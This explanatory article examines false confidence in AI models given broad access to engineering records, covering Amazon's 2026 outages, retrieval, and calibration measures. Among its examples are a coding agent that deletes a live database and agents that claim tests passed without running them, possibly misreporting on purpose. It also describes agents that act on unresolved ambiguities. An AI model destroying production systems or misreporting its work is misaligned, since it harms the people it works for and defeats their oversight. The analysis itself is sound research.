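# False confidence in AI models given broad access to engineering information

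## What engineering context is and how a model gets it

False confidence in an AI model is confidence that exceeds what the evidence and the model's record justify. The model may state that confidence as a probability, or show it by acting without checking. In engineering, companies now let models read their code, logs, design documents, tickets and internal wikis. When a model is given or retrieves this material, it becomes part of the model's context, which is everything the model can read when it answers: the request, supplied files, search results and tool output. Engineering context lets a model answer questions about a particular system that it could otherwise only guess at, and it raises accuracy in many experiments. But a model can still misread the material, miss how one part of the system depends on another, or recommend something the evidence does not support, and its answer may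 sound as confident as a correct one.

### The Amazon retail incident of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's online shop had several outages within about a week. In a public statement answering press reports, Amazon wrote that only one of them involved an AI tool, and that in this one an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". (An internal wiki is a set of pages that employees write and edit, often to describe systems or explain procedures.) According to the company, its systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have. The statement does not date the incident, name the tool or describe the advice.

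Amazon says the cause was the last of those events and calls it "unrelated to AI". Despite the apparent tension, this is compatible with the sentence about inaccurate advice. Engineers get bad advice from many places, and a system that limits the reach of any one change would have contained this mistake whatever its origin. On this view, the tool contributed the error, but most of the damage came from weak safeguards. Which one people call the cause depends partly on which problem they want to fix.

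The Financial Times reported a broader story, based on internal emails and a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, writes that Amazon described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", engineers' slang for how much else a fault takes down with it, and connected the trend with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and somebody had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. She also cites documents CNBC obtained, in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. Amazon replies that the meeting was a routine weekly review, that no incident involved AI-written code, and that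 the Financial Times has since corrected some of its original reporting.

How much AI contributed beyond the one incident is therefore still in dispute. The deleted line shows that somebody preparing the meeting thought AI-assisted changes were part of a pattern, but not that they were right, since the line could have been cut because it was wrong. The two sides are also describing somewhat different events, since the pattern in the draft went back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement covers a few outages in a single week.

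Amazon's approval rules are also disputed. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off their AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies having introduced any such rule. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, again drawing on internal documents that other outlets had reported, describes three months of stricter review and fuller documentation for roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Amazon's denial, as worded, does not cover this broader measure, which would apply to risky changes whether a person or an AI had suggested them.

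Amazon also hasn't said which outage the wiki advice belongs to. On 2 March shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, with a reported 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The larger outage came on 5 March. Rooprai (2026), writing for Reuters, reports that it began at about 2 p.m. Eastern time and peaked at about 22,000 user reports on the tracking site Downdetector, and quotes Amazon as attributing it to a software code deployment. Canadian Occupational Safety gives a reported loss of 6.3 million orders for that day. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*, which relays other outlets' reporting, mentions an internal review that named Amazon's AI assistant Q as a primary contributor on 2 March, and an unapproved production change as a key factor on 5 March. The wiki advice may well belong to the 2 March outage, but that is an inference. None of this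 reporting gives evidence linking the advice to the far larger losses of 5 March. GeekWire reported that Amazon also rebutted the Financial Times in a separate dispute about its cloud business and its coding tool Kiro, but that dispute concerns earlier outages.

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary on the case, describes the tool's advice as "confident", but nothing in Amazon's statement supports that. The tool may have hedged, and the engineer may have ignored the hedge. Amazon's account shows only that advice drawn from internal documentation was wrong and that someone acted on it.

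### What engineering context consists of

Some engineering records are more reliable than wiki pages. Code is the most direct evidence of what a program will do, but the copy in the repository can differ from the copy running in production. Version history lists each change to the code with its date, its author and usually a short message giving the reason. Telemetry consists of the records a running system produces: logs, which list events; metrics, which are quantities measured over time, such as failed orders per minute; and traces, which follow a single request through all the services that handle it.

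Other records are descriptions of a system written by people. Tickets contain fault reports and requests for work. A ticket records what its writer believed at the time, and engineers often close tickets without correcting a first guess that turned out wrong. Design documents describe what the designers meant to build, and requirements state what the system must do, sometimes to satisfy a contract or a regulator. In hardware, a parts list (a "bill of materials") gives every component with its version and its place in the assembly. The software counterpart lists the outside libraries that a program uses.

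These records are evidence of different things, so a model that treats them all alike will make mistakes even if every record was accurate when written. Recent telemetry is better evidence than the design document of how a pump or a payment service behaves today. For how it should behave, the design document and the requirements are better evidence, because the telemetry may have recorded a fault. The records also age differently, since logs gain an entry with every event while a wiki page stays the same until someone edits it, and its wording often doesn't show how old it is.

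Some of what a model needs was never written down, so even broad access to a company's records won't provide it. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, says large firms find AI tools harder to introduce because their older code has less documentation and gives the tools less to search, which makes the context harder to find.

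### How the material reaches the model

The simplest way to give a model engineering context is to include it in the prompt, the text a person gives the model. For example, an engineer pastes in an error message and the file it came from, and asks what went wrong. The engineer controls exactly what the model reads. This helps if they know what matters, but if they don't, the model gets only the files that fit their own theory of the fault. The prompt must also fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and a large company's code and logs exceed that many times over.

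Retrieval deals with the problem of size by searching a store of documents or data and putting only the results into the context. In a common design, a program first cuts the documents into passages of a few hundred words. A second model, an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns that into a vector as well, and the program scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two:

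similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's vector, and a score near 1 means the two point in almost the same direction. The program copies the highest-scoring passages, often only a handful, into the model's context along with the question. The formula doesn't account for whether a passage is true, current, or written by someone who knew the subject. Designers can add checks for these, such as filtering by date or favouring official documents, and many also combine the vector score with keyword search. Without such additions, an outdated page on the right subject will tend to outrank a current page that describes the same thing in different words.

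An agent is a model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their results before it answers or acts. The model writes a request, say for the last hour of logs from one service. The software around the model runs the request and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the enlarged context and either writes another request or answers. This is much closer to how an engineer investigates. An agent that finds a strange entry in a log can open the code that wrote it, then look up who last changed that code. The model's early guesses therefore determine what it reads later, and the model decides when it has read enough.

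Agents can usually make changes as well as read. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. The agent was supposed to remove duplicates, but because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, it treated the live system as safe to delete. It erased the network, the services and a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. He wrote afterwards that by letting the agent carry out the changes end to end, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. The agent's wrong view of the system came from the laptop's setup, not a stale document, and nobody compared that view with the real system before the agent acted.

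Most commercial products mix these routes, and outsiders often cannot tell which one brought a given fact to the model. Amazon wrote in a statement that "an AI tool" drew on the wiki, while the spokesperson quoted in Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* said "an agent" did. These descriptions fit both an assistant that retrieved the page for a single answer and an agent that found it during a longer task.

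### From source to recommendation

However the context reaches the model, a recommendation is the last of several steps. A source exists, a search or a person finds it, and the model reads it, connects it with other facts, and turns all of this into advice. An invented example shows how an error can enter at each step.

Suppose an online shop's checkout service requests the total of every order from a pricing service and stops waiting after two seconds. An engineer wants to shorten that limit and asks a model whether 500 milliseconds is safe. The answer depends on how long the pricing service takes to reply. Three sources have relevant information: a two-year-old wiki page that gives a figure of 200 milliseconds, current metrics, and the code. If nobody had ever measured the reply times, the model couldn't find them by searching.

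Next, a search for pricing and time limits returns the wiki page and a configuration file. It misses the code of a separate tax service, which contains neither term, and the metrics, which are in a different store. The model now has relevant material that may still not be enough to answer the question. Researchers call context that contains enough information to answer a question "sufficient context."

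Once information is in its context, the model can still misread it. The 200 milliseconds on the wiki page is a median, so half of all replies took longer. The model might take the figure for an upper limit, as engineers reading in a hurry also do.

Connecting the facts is harder, because the connection may not appear in any one document. Since the page's author last edited it, the pricing service has begun to call the tax service for orders going abroad, which adds 600 milliseconds. A foreign order therefore takes around 800 milliseconds, and most foreign orders would fail under the new limit. The checkout service depends on the tax service, meaning that a change or fault in the tax service can affect checkout, even though the checkout code never mentions it. A model can miss this dependency because the tax service's code never reached its context, or because it had the code and failed to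 connect the facts. The two failures look identical from outside but need different repairs. Loker's example in Nolan seems related. An AI assistant had produced code that looked valid but rested on faulty assumptions about the underlying system, and by his account it would have taken down the company's production database. He does not say whether the assistant lacked the information or had it and failed to use it.

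Finally, the model advises that the lower limit is safe to adopt. Evidence supports a claim when it gives good reason to accept it. The evidence here shows at most that half of all replies arrived within 200 milliseconds two years ago, but the recommendation covers all orders now. A model can overreach in this way even after reading every source correctly, by claiming more than the sources support. It could have abstained instead. Abstention includes both declining to answer and asking for missing information, which in this case is the current reply times of the slowest orders, split by destination. If the model attaches a 95% probability to its advice, one can also check its calibration, meaning how often its answers at 95% prove correct.

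Root cause analysis, the search for the original fault behind a failure rather than its symptoms, depends on the same chain. Suppose the engineer makes the change and foreign orders start to fail. The symptom is a run of checkout errors in the logs, and a model that reads only those logs may attribute the failure to the checkout service's latest release. The original fault is a time limit that someone set without knowing about the tax service.

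In the Amazon case, the trouble began at the start of the chain, with a page that was already out of date when something found it and put it into the tool's context. The word "inferred" allows two accounts of how the tool then read the page. The page may have contained an instruction that had once been correct, which the tool read accurately and passed on. In that case, its only mistake was to treat an old description as good evidence about the present system. Or the page may have left the point open and the tool filled the gap, adding a misreading to the stale source. Amazon has not published enough to decide between them. The tool may also have missed a dependency, given how far the effects spread, but Amazon attributes the spread to its own systems.

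On either account, the advice went further than an outdated page could support. The obvious check was to compare the page with the current code or configuration, which the engineer could have done, as could the tool if it had access to them. Whether either tried is not on record. One Amazon engineer, whom Nolan quotes anonymously, says that people now rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". This is only one engineer's comment, and it is about code rather than advice, but it is a reason not to count on engineers to catch a model's mistakes.

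## What false confidence is and how it is measured

Amazon's tool showed false confidence if it was more confident than its evidence and track record justified. Amazon has published neither the tool's level of confidence nor the level that was justified.

### What the definition covers

A model can state its confidence in an answer or show it by acting on the answer. The evidence the model has for that answer can justify the confidence, and so can the model's record, which is the share of similar answers, given with similar confidence, that proved correct. An engineer can measure the record by counting but has to judge the evidence case by case.

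High confidence is therefore false only when accuracy falls short of it. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz on reading values from charts and asked for their confidence on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9 on average and got 97.1% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated nearly the same confidence, 97.8, but got 84.3% right, so its confidence was false. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89.3 and getting 97.1% right.

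False confidence differs from error. A model that assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right 60% of the time makes many errors without false confidence. Research on code often covers only errors that come with false confidence. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) defines an overconfident failure as a program that fails its tests despite a high reliability score.

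A model fabricates when it makes up a fact, a file or a reason, even if it hedges. It can also be falsely confident about a figure that is in its context, such as the median reply time in the checkout example. Fabrication and false confidence often occur together. Sánchez documents a production case in which a model gave accurate numbers with confident, invented explanations.

Identifying false confidence, as defined here, does not require knowing whether the model meant to mislead. Deception does require that aim, which an engineer can rarely establish from the output. An agent that reports that tests passed when it never ran them may have lost track of its own work or may be deliberately misreporting it. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on agents that promise what they cannot do, lists agents that overstate what they have finished separately from models that break public promises for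 gain. Intent still matters when choosing a fix, because better records of its own actions might help a confused agent but would do little about a deceptive one.

Excessive trust is a mistake the reader makes. Engineers who stop reviewing a model's code trust it too much, even if the model accurately reports a 60% chance that each change is correct. A falsely confident model, meanwhile, may only waste a careful reader's time.

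### Three hard cases

Suppose the model in the checkout example is 95% confident in its advice that the shorter limit is safe, with only the old median as evidence. The advice is right, but only because the shop happened to stop taking the slow foreign orders last week. The confidence is still false, because the model had no good reason for 95%. A score based on outcomes will reward this false confidence until enough similar guesses have gone wrong to show in the record. If such guesses kept being right 95% of the time, the record would justify the confidence, and the model would presumably have some source of information that the engineer can't see.

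A model can be wrong without being falsely confident if it gives a fair warning. In this example, it could have said 30% and explained that it had not seen current reply times. But the warning has to vary with the risk, because adding "please verify" to every answer doesn't help the engineer decide which ones to verify.

An agent that acts without stating its confidence is harder to judge because there is no number to compare with its record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) offers a standard for this case. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, which assumes that only one reservation fits the name. Under the standard, the agent may act only if its tools have shown that assumption to be true, if the user has answered a question about it, or if the agent discloses the doubt while the user can still reverse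 the action. An agent that acts without meeting any of these conditions shows false confidence because it treats an unresolved question as settled.

In one experiment, 36 earlier agents handled 16 requests of this type. When the search returned only one record with a count of two matches, the agents acted in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when it listed both records. Most agents could report the count when asked separately, which means many acted despite having the warning. The newest models in the experiment (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) opened the second record and never acted.

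Those same three models acted in 93% to 100% of runs when the search returned one of two matching records and gave no sign of the other. Acting on the wrong reservation would be a serious mistake but not false confidence, because the search tool's description implied a full list and nothing the agent had seen contradicted it. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat this condition as a test of the interface more than of the agent.

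A model's stated confidence is related to how it acts, but measuring one does not replace measuring the other. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helped predict whether each of four models would abstain. But *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) found that 12 models shown a full panel of market indicators forecast unpredictable price movements in 54.0% of cases, though they could have declined. Only 7.5% of cases had a forecast at least 15 points away from even odds. A forecast of 52% is arguably an honest answer to such a question, so the 54.0% overstates the fault. Still, a team that logged only the percentages would see mostly near-even odds and miss how often the models answered instead of declining.

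### Calibration and discrimination

Where a model does state probabilities, there are two separate things to measure: calibration and discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the exact condition for calibration, with C for confidence and Z for correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C

When a calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to its answers, 70% of those answers are right. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

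For N answers, let pᵢ be the confidence in answer i and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gaps. Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc(b) their accuracy and conf(b) their mean confidence:

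ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win:

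AUROC = Pr(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ Pr(p_right = p_wrong)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Finally, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, use mean confidence on incorrect predictions, where W is the set of wrong answers and |W| their number:

mean confidence on wrong answers = (1/|W|) Σ_{i in W} pᵢ

### Two assistants with the same accuracy

Suppose two assistants each give an engineer ten recommendations, six of which are right. Assistant A states 90% confidence in every recommendation. Assistant B states 90% confidence in its six right recommendations and 30% in its four wrong ones.

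| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 66% |
| Overconfidence | 30 points | 6 points |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.042 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 90% | 30% |

Overconfidence helps the engineer decide how much to discount an assistant's claims as a whole. A's estimates imply one mistake in ten answers, but it makes four. B's estimates imply 3.4 mistakes, close to the four it makes. B's overconfidence is small because its estimates are 10 points too low on the right answers and 30 points too high on the wrong ones, and these gaps partly cancel. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps, so they don't cancel, and comes to 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18.

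AUROC is the most useful number for deciding what to check. Suppose the engineer has time to check four recommendations. B's confidence is lowest on the four wrong ones, so the engineer finds them all. A's confidence doesn't help the engineer choose which four to check, so the engineer finds 1.6 mistakes on average and misses the other 2.4.

Mean confidence on wrong answers matters when people skip review of answers above some confidence threshold, which is a common shortcut. If the threshold is 80%, all four of A's mistakes go unreviewed and none of B's do. An average can hide a single mistake made with 99% confidence, so anyone setting such a threshold should also look at the most confident errors one by one.

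The Brier score is good for comparing assistants on the same tasks. For A it is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 that an assistant would get by saying 50% every time. The score mixes calibration with discrimination, but a standard decomposition separates them:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when accuracy at each confidence level differs more from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both assistants. A's score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24, and B's is 0.042 − 0.24 + 0.24. Most of B's advantage comes from resolution.

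### Real models with one property and not the other

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its mean estimate on the 87 valid problems was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, again worse than answering 50% every time. The problems it solved did tend to have higher estimates, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could use these estimates to choose which problems to try first, but not to judge how likely the model is to solve them.

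Small models can show the opposite pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers to the same question, using Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. On 842 questions, calibrated stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.033 against 0.068, because it stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%. Its resolution was only half that of agreement among answers, which had the better Brier score.

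So a good ECE alone is weak evidence that a model's confidence will be useful. Discrimination also varies by subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured it for 33 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many fields, and GPT-5.4's AUROC ranged from 0.818 in one domain to 0.539 in another. A company can't assume that a figure from a general exam holds for its own deployment logs.

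### How far stated confidence can be trusted

Measured confidence also depends on how the model is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, to pick one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to either answer or pass, with a penalty for wrong answers. The three measures barely agreed, with rank correlations of 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247 (1 would be perfect agreement). About 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher, and in about a quarter of those cases the same model chose to pass when a wrong answer carried a penalty.

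Larger models' stated confidence appears steadier, at least under mild rewording. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two similar ways of asking for a confidence score on 100 questions, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence fairly stable when the scale or individual words changed, but less so in models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. These findings are compatible with the poor agreement in the Qwen models, which were much smaller and faced different kinds of question, not just different wording. This evidence doesn't show whether a frontier model's percentages would match its choices under a penalty.

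Chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). An engineer who pastes in a model's advice as a colleague's suggestion may get a lower confidence rating, but this helps only if the rating drops more for bad advice than for good advice.

Confidence can also be measured from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer, but these shift with the prompt too. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, and the average AUROC of the word probabilities rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Signals from inside the network may work better. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three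 small coding models, and these classifiers had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine settings. This method requires a stock of graded tasks and access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually lack.

Even a real improvement in calibration may not help an engineer find errors. If Assistant A's stated confidence were lowered by 30 points, to 60% on every recommendation, its overconfidence and ECE would fall to zero, its Brier score would improve from 0.33 to 0.24, and its mean confidence on wrong answers would drop from 90% to 60%. But its AUROC would stay at 0.5, and the engineer still couldn't tell which four recommendations are wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that AUROC, in turn, doesn't change when a model inflates every estimate by the same amount. An evaluation therefore needs at least one measure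 of calibration and at least one, such as AUROC, of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Rathnasuriya and Yang converted the average word-level probability of each program into an estimated chance of passing its tests. For CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, this improved the Brier score on one set of tasks from 0.459 to 0.248. Using the model's overall pass rate as the estimate for every program would have scored almost as well.

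Prompting a model to be more critical can lower its confidence without making it better at telling working code from broken code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review code changes for 100 software tasks, written by agents built on the same model. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, when the true rate was 35%. Telling it to look for bugs first reduced its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its estimates and actual success rates, from 0.42 to 0.30. However, its estimates fell by about as much on working changes (11 points) as on broken ones (12 points), and AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate the two, went from 0.58 to 0.55. A standard statistical rescaling of the original estimates reduced ECE much further, to 0.01.

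The same instruction may have had more effect on Claude Opus 4.5. Its estimates fell by 16 points on broken changes and 8 on working ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 27 and 22 successes in 100 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect or produced a spurious one.

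## Whether more context gives the model enough to answer

Companies often respond to a model that guesses about their systems by giving it more of their records. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The model makes mistakes mainly because it lacks facts about the particular system.
2. Access to the company's records supplies the facts that decide the question.
3. The model reads those facts correctly and connects them.
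4. When the deciding facts are missing, the model points this out and abstains.

If all four are true, broad access should remove most false confidence, because the model will either have good evidence for its answer or not give one. If any is false, a model with full access can still be confidently wrong.

### The case for more context

Supporters of giving models more context often describe context as the bottleneck for AI agents. The summary of Thoughtworks' *Why context is the real bottleneck for AI agents* (2026) calls it "the missing link for agentic AI". jedi.be's blog post *The Context Development Lifecycle* argues that coding agents can already write features and fix bugs, which makes context "the new constraint". Choosing and preparing this context is now called context engineering. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), by a Thoughtworks technologist, quotes a colleague's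 definition of it as "curating what the model sees so that you get a better result".

Thoughtworks, a consultancy that works on AI projects, and Workday, which sells business software, both call context the bottleneck. Both stand to gain if customers believe that their agents mainly lack context, so independent evidence should count for more than the companies' claims.

Few of these writers claim that more context is always better. Thoughtworks' *Why context engineering is like teaching AI to skip stones* calls for "the right parts of the right context at the right time". Colwell, in *An Agent Walks Into a Bar*, written for Workday, says the bottleneck is "clean, current context" rather than access. In her example, an agent approves the bill for a team dinner under a global expenses policy it found on a shared drive, but a regional addendum governed the case, and two of the diners were contingent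 workers with a lower limit. The jedi.be post warns that outdated guidance misleads agents without anyone noticing, and Workday concedes that most day-to-day judgment is never recorded in formal files.

These concessions matter especially for broad access. A company that opens its whole wiki to a model has given it the global policy and perhaps the addendum, but it has not selected which documents the model should use, and the careful version of the argument relies on that selection.

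### Evidence that access helps

The most impressive gain comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), which tested models on 300 statements from the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. The scientists who wrote the reports had labelled their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high. The researchers removed the labels and asked models to restore them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right without search and 89.3% with online search.

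More reasoning helped far less than search. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7% with no extra reasoning, peaked at 45.0%, then fell to 35.7% as its reasoning grew longer. With search it scored 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that "access to the right evidence" limits models on such claims more than the ability to reason does.

Search also made the models less likely to choose too high a label. On a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high), Flash's average error in that direction shrank from 0.265 to 0.097. But the labels describe the confidence that the model attributes to scientists, not its confidence in its own answer, so the result doesn't show that search reduces false confidence.

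The accuracy figure is also in doubt because Gemini may have found the answers in its search results. The IPCC reports print each label directly after its statement, and the paper describes no step to exclude those reports from the search. If Gemini did find the labels there, the experiment shows that search works very well when the answer is written down where a search can find it. That is true of some engineering questions, such as which version of a library a service uses, but there is usually no written answer to whether a shorter time limit is safe for every order.

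*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) avoids this uncertainty because the experimenter chose the passages. On 532 general-knowledge questions, three small models gave exactly the right answer 12.0% of the time from memory. With passages containing the answer, they scored between 53.3% and 72.8%. Part of the gap arose because one model declined nearly all questions of one type when it had no passages. The result is still good evidence that missing facts cause many errors on factual questions, and that even small models can use the right passage when they have it.

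### Missing facts and missing skill

The premise that models err mainly because they lack facts has much weaker support in coding tasks. Many developers now keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md with their code. Coding agents read this file before they start work, and it typically describes how the project is organized, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They collected 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and added 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Four agents attempted the tasks without a file and with an AI-generated one. The agents also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if the agent's change passed all the tests.

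Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the popular projects and by 2 points on the lesser-known ones. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also made the agents' work 20% to 23% more expensive.

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code. But descriptions of a project's layout did not speed up their search for the files they needed to change.

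In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) looked at why coding agents fail. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex attempted up to 17 tasks under three conditions: no guidance, the whole AGENTS.md file, or a set of wiki pages to open as needed. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no guidance and 55.6% with either the file or the wiki. Codex passed 58.8% with no guidance, 56.9% with the file and 52.9% with the wiki.

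Khatri then examined four near misses, in which the agent's code failed only a few tests. One task required a program to renew its login token before the token expired, but the agent's code waited for a failure and then tried again. In another, the agent learned the relevant rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri attributes all four failures to a lack of skill rather than of facts.

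That diagnosis is one person's reading of four cases, and it is open to dispute. A design note saying that this project always renews tokens early could well have prevented the first mistake. The experiment was also small. By Khatri's own calculation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, and a reliable test for a 10-point effect would need 120 to 200 tasks.

In one project, however, the added context seemed to help. The file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt, compared with 2.44 times with the file and 1.67 times with the wiki. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, but it makes sense that a file would help most when it contains something the agent can't easily learn from the code.

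Both experiments compared agents given only the code with agents given the code and a guide to it, so they provide little evidence about the value of logs, tickets or design documents. Gloaguen and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite the descriptions of their new tasks to be precise and complete, which may have removed ambiguities that a company's notes would help resolve. The results do suggest that once an agent can read the code, another description of it adds little, and that many of the remaining failures have other causes.

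### Relevant context and sufficient context

The premise that access supplies the deciding facts is harder to test, because a document can be on the right subject without settling the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, introduced a term for this difference. Let Q be a question and C the context that comes with it. Then:

C is sufficient for Q ⇔ there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C

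"Plausible" means A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. The context must also contain everything needed for a definite answer. Context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

For example, suppose an engineer wants to delete an old database table and asks a model whether any program still reads it. A search returns three records:

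| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design document | The reporting service was the table's first reader | Whether other programs began to read it later |
| Closed ticket | The reporting service has moved to another database | Whether it was the only reader left |
| 30 days of access logs | No program read the table in that period | Whether a program reads it less often than monthly |

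The records don't rule out a finance program that reads the table once a quarter, although all three are accurate and relevant and together make deletion look safe. The context is therefore insufficient, and a model that answers "no program reads it" has gone beyond the evidence. A complete list of the programs with permission to read the table, and their current code, would be sufficient.

Joren and colleagues allow a model to combine facts from several places, but not to supply a missing connection. In their example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born. Similarly, the ticket doesn't establish that the reporting service was the last reader. Ambiguity can also make context insufficient. If the company has test and live copies of the table under the same name, the context must show which copy each record describes.

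Sufficient context can still be wrong. A wiki page stating that no program has read the table since 2024 would be sufficient to answer the engineer's question, even if the finance program started reading it last month. The outdated page in the Amazon incident may have been sufficient in this sense. Joren and colleagues chose this definition so that the check would work when nobody yet knows the right answer, but this means it can't detect an outdated source. A team therefore has to check separately whether a retrieved page answers the question and whether it is still true.

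### What models do when the context is insufficient

Joren and colleagues used this definition to test whether models abstain when they should. They took about 1,450 questions from three public collections and had a model label each question's context as sufficient or insufficient. Another model then sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In Musique, one of the collections, questions require combining several facts, and 55.4% of them had insufficient context.

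Giving models retrieved passages raised their accuracy overall, but it also made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate dropped from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%.

A model with better evidence should answer more often, so a drop in abstention is not a fault in itself. But when the context was insufficient, the models gave wrong answers in many cases where they should have abstained, especially on questions that required several facts. They also made mistakes when the context was sufficient, more often by answering wrongly than by abstaining. Better retrieval would not have prevented those mistakes, because the facts were already in the context.

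The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues give several explanations. Sometimes the model already knew the answer from its training, or knew the one fact that the passages lacked. Sometimes the question had only two possible answers, so a guess had an even chance of being right.

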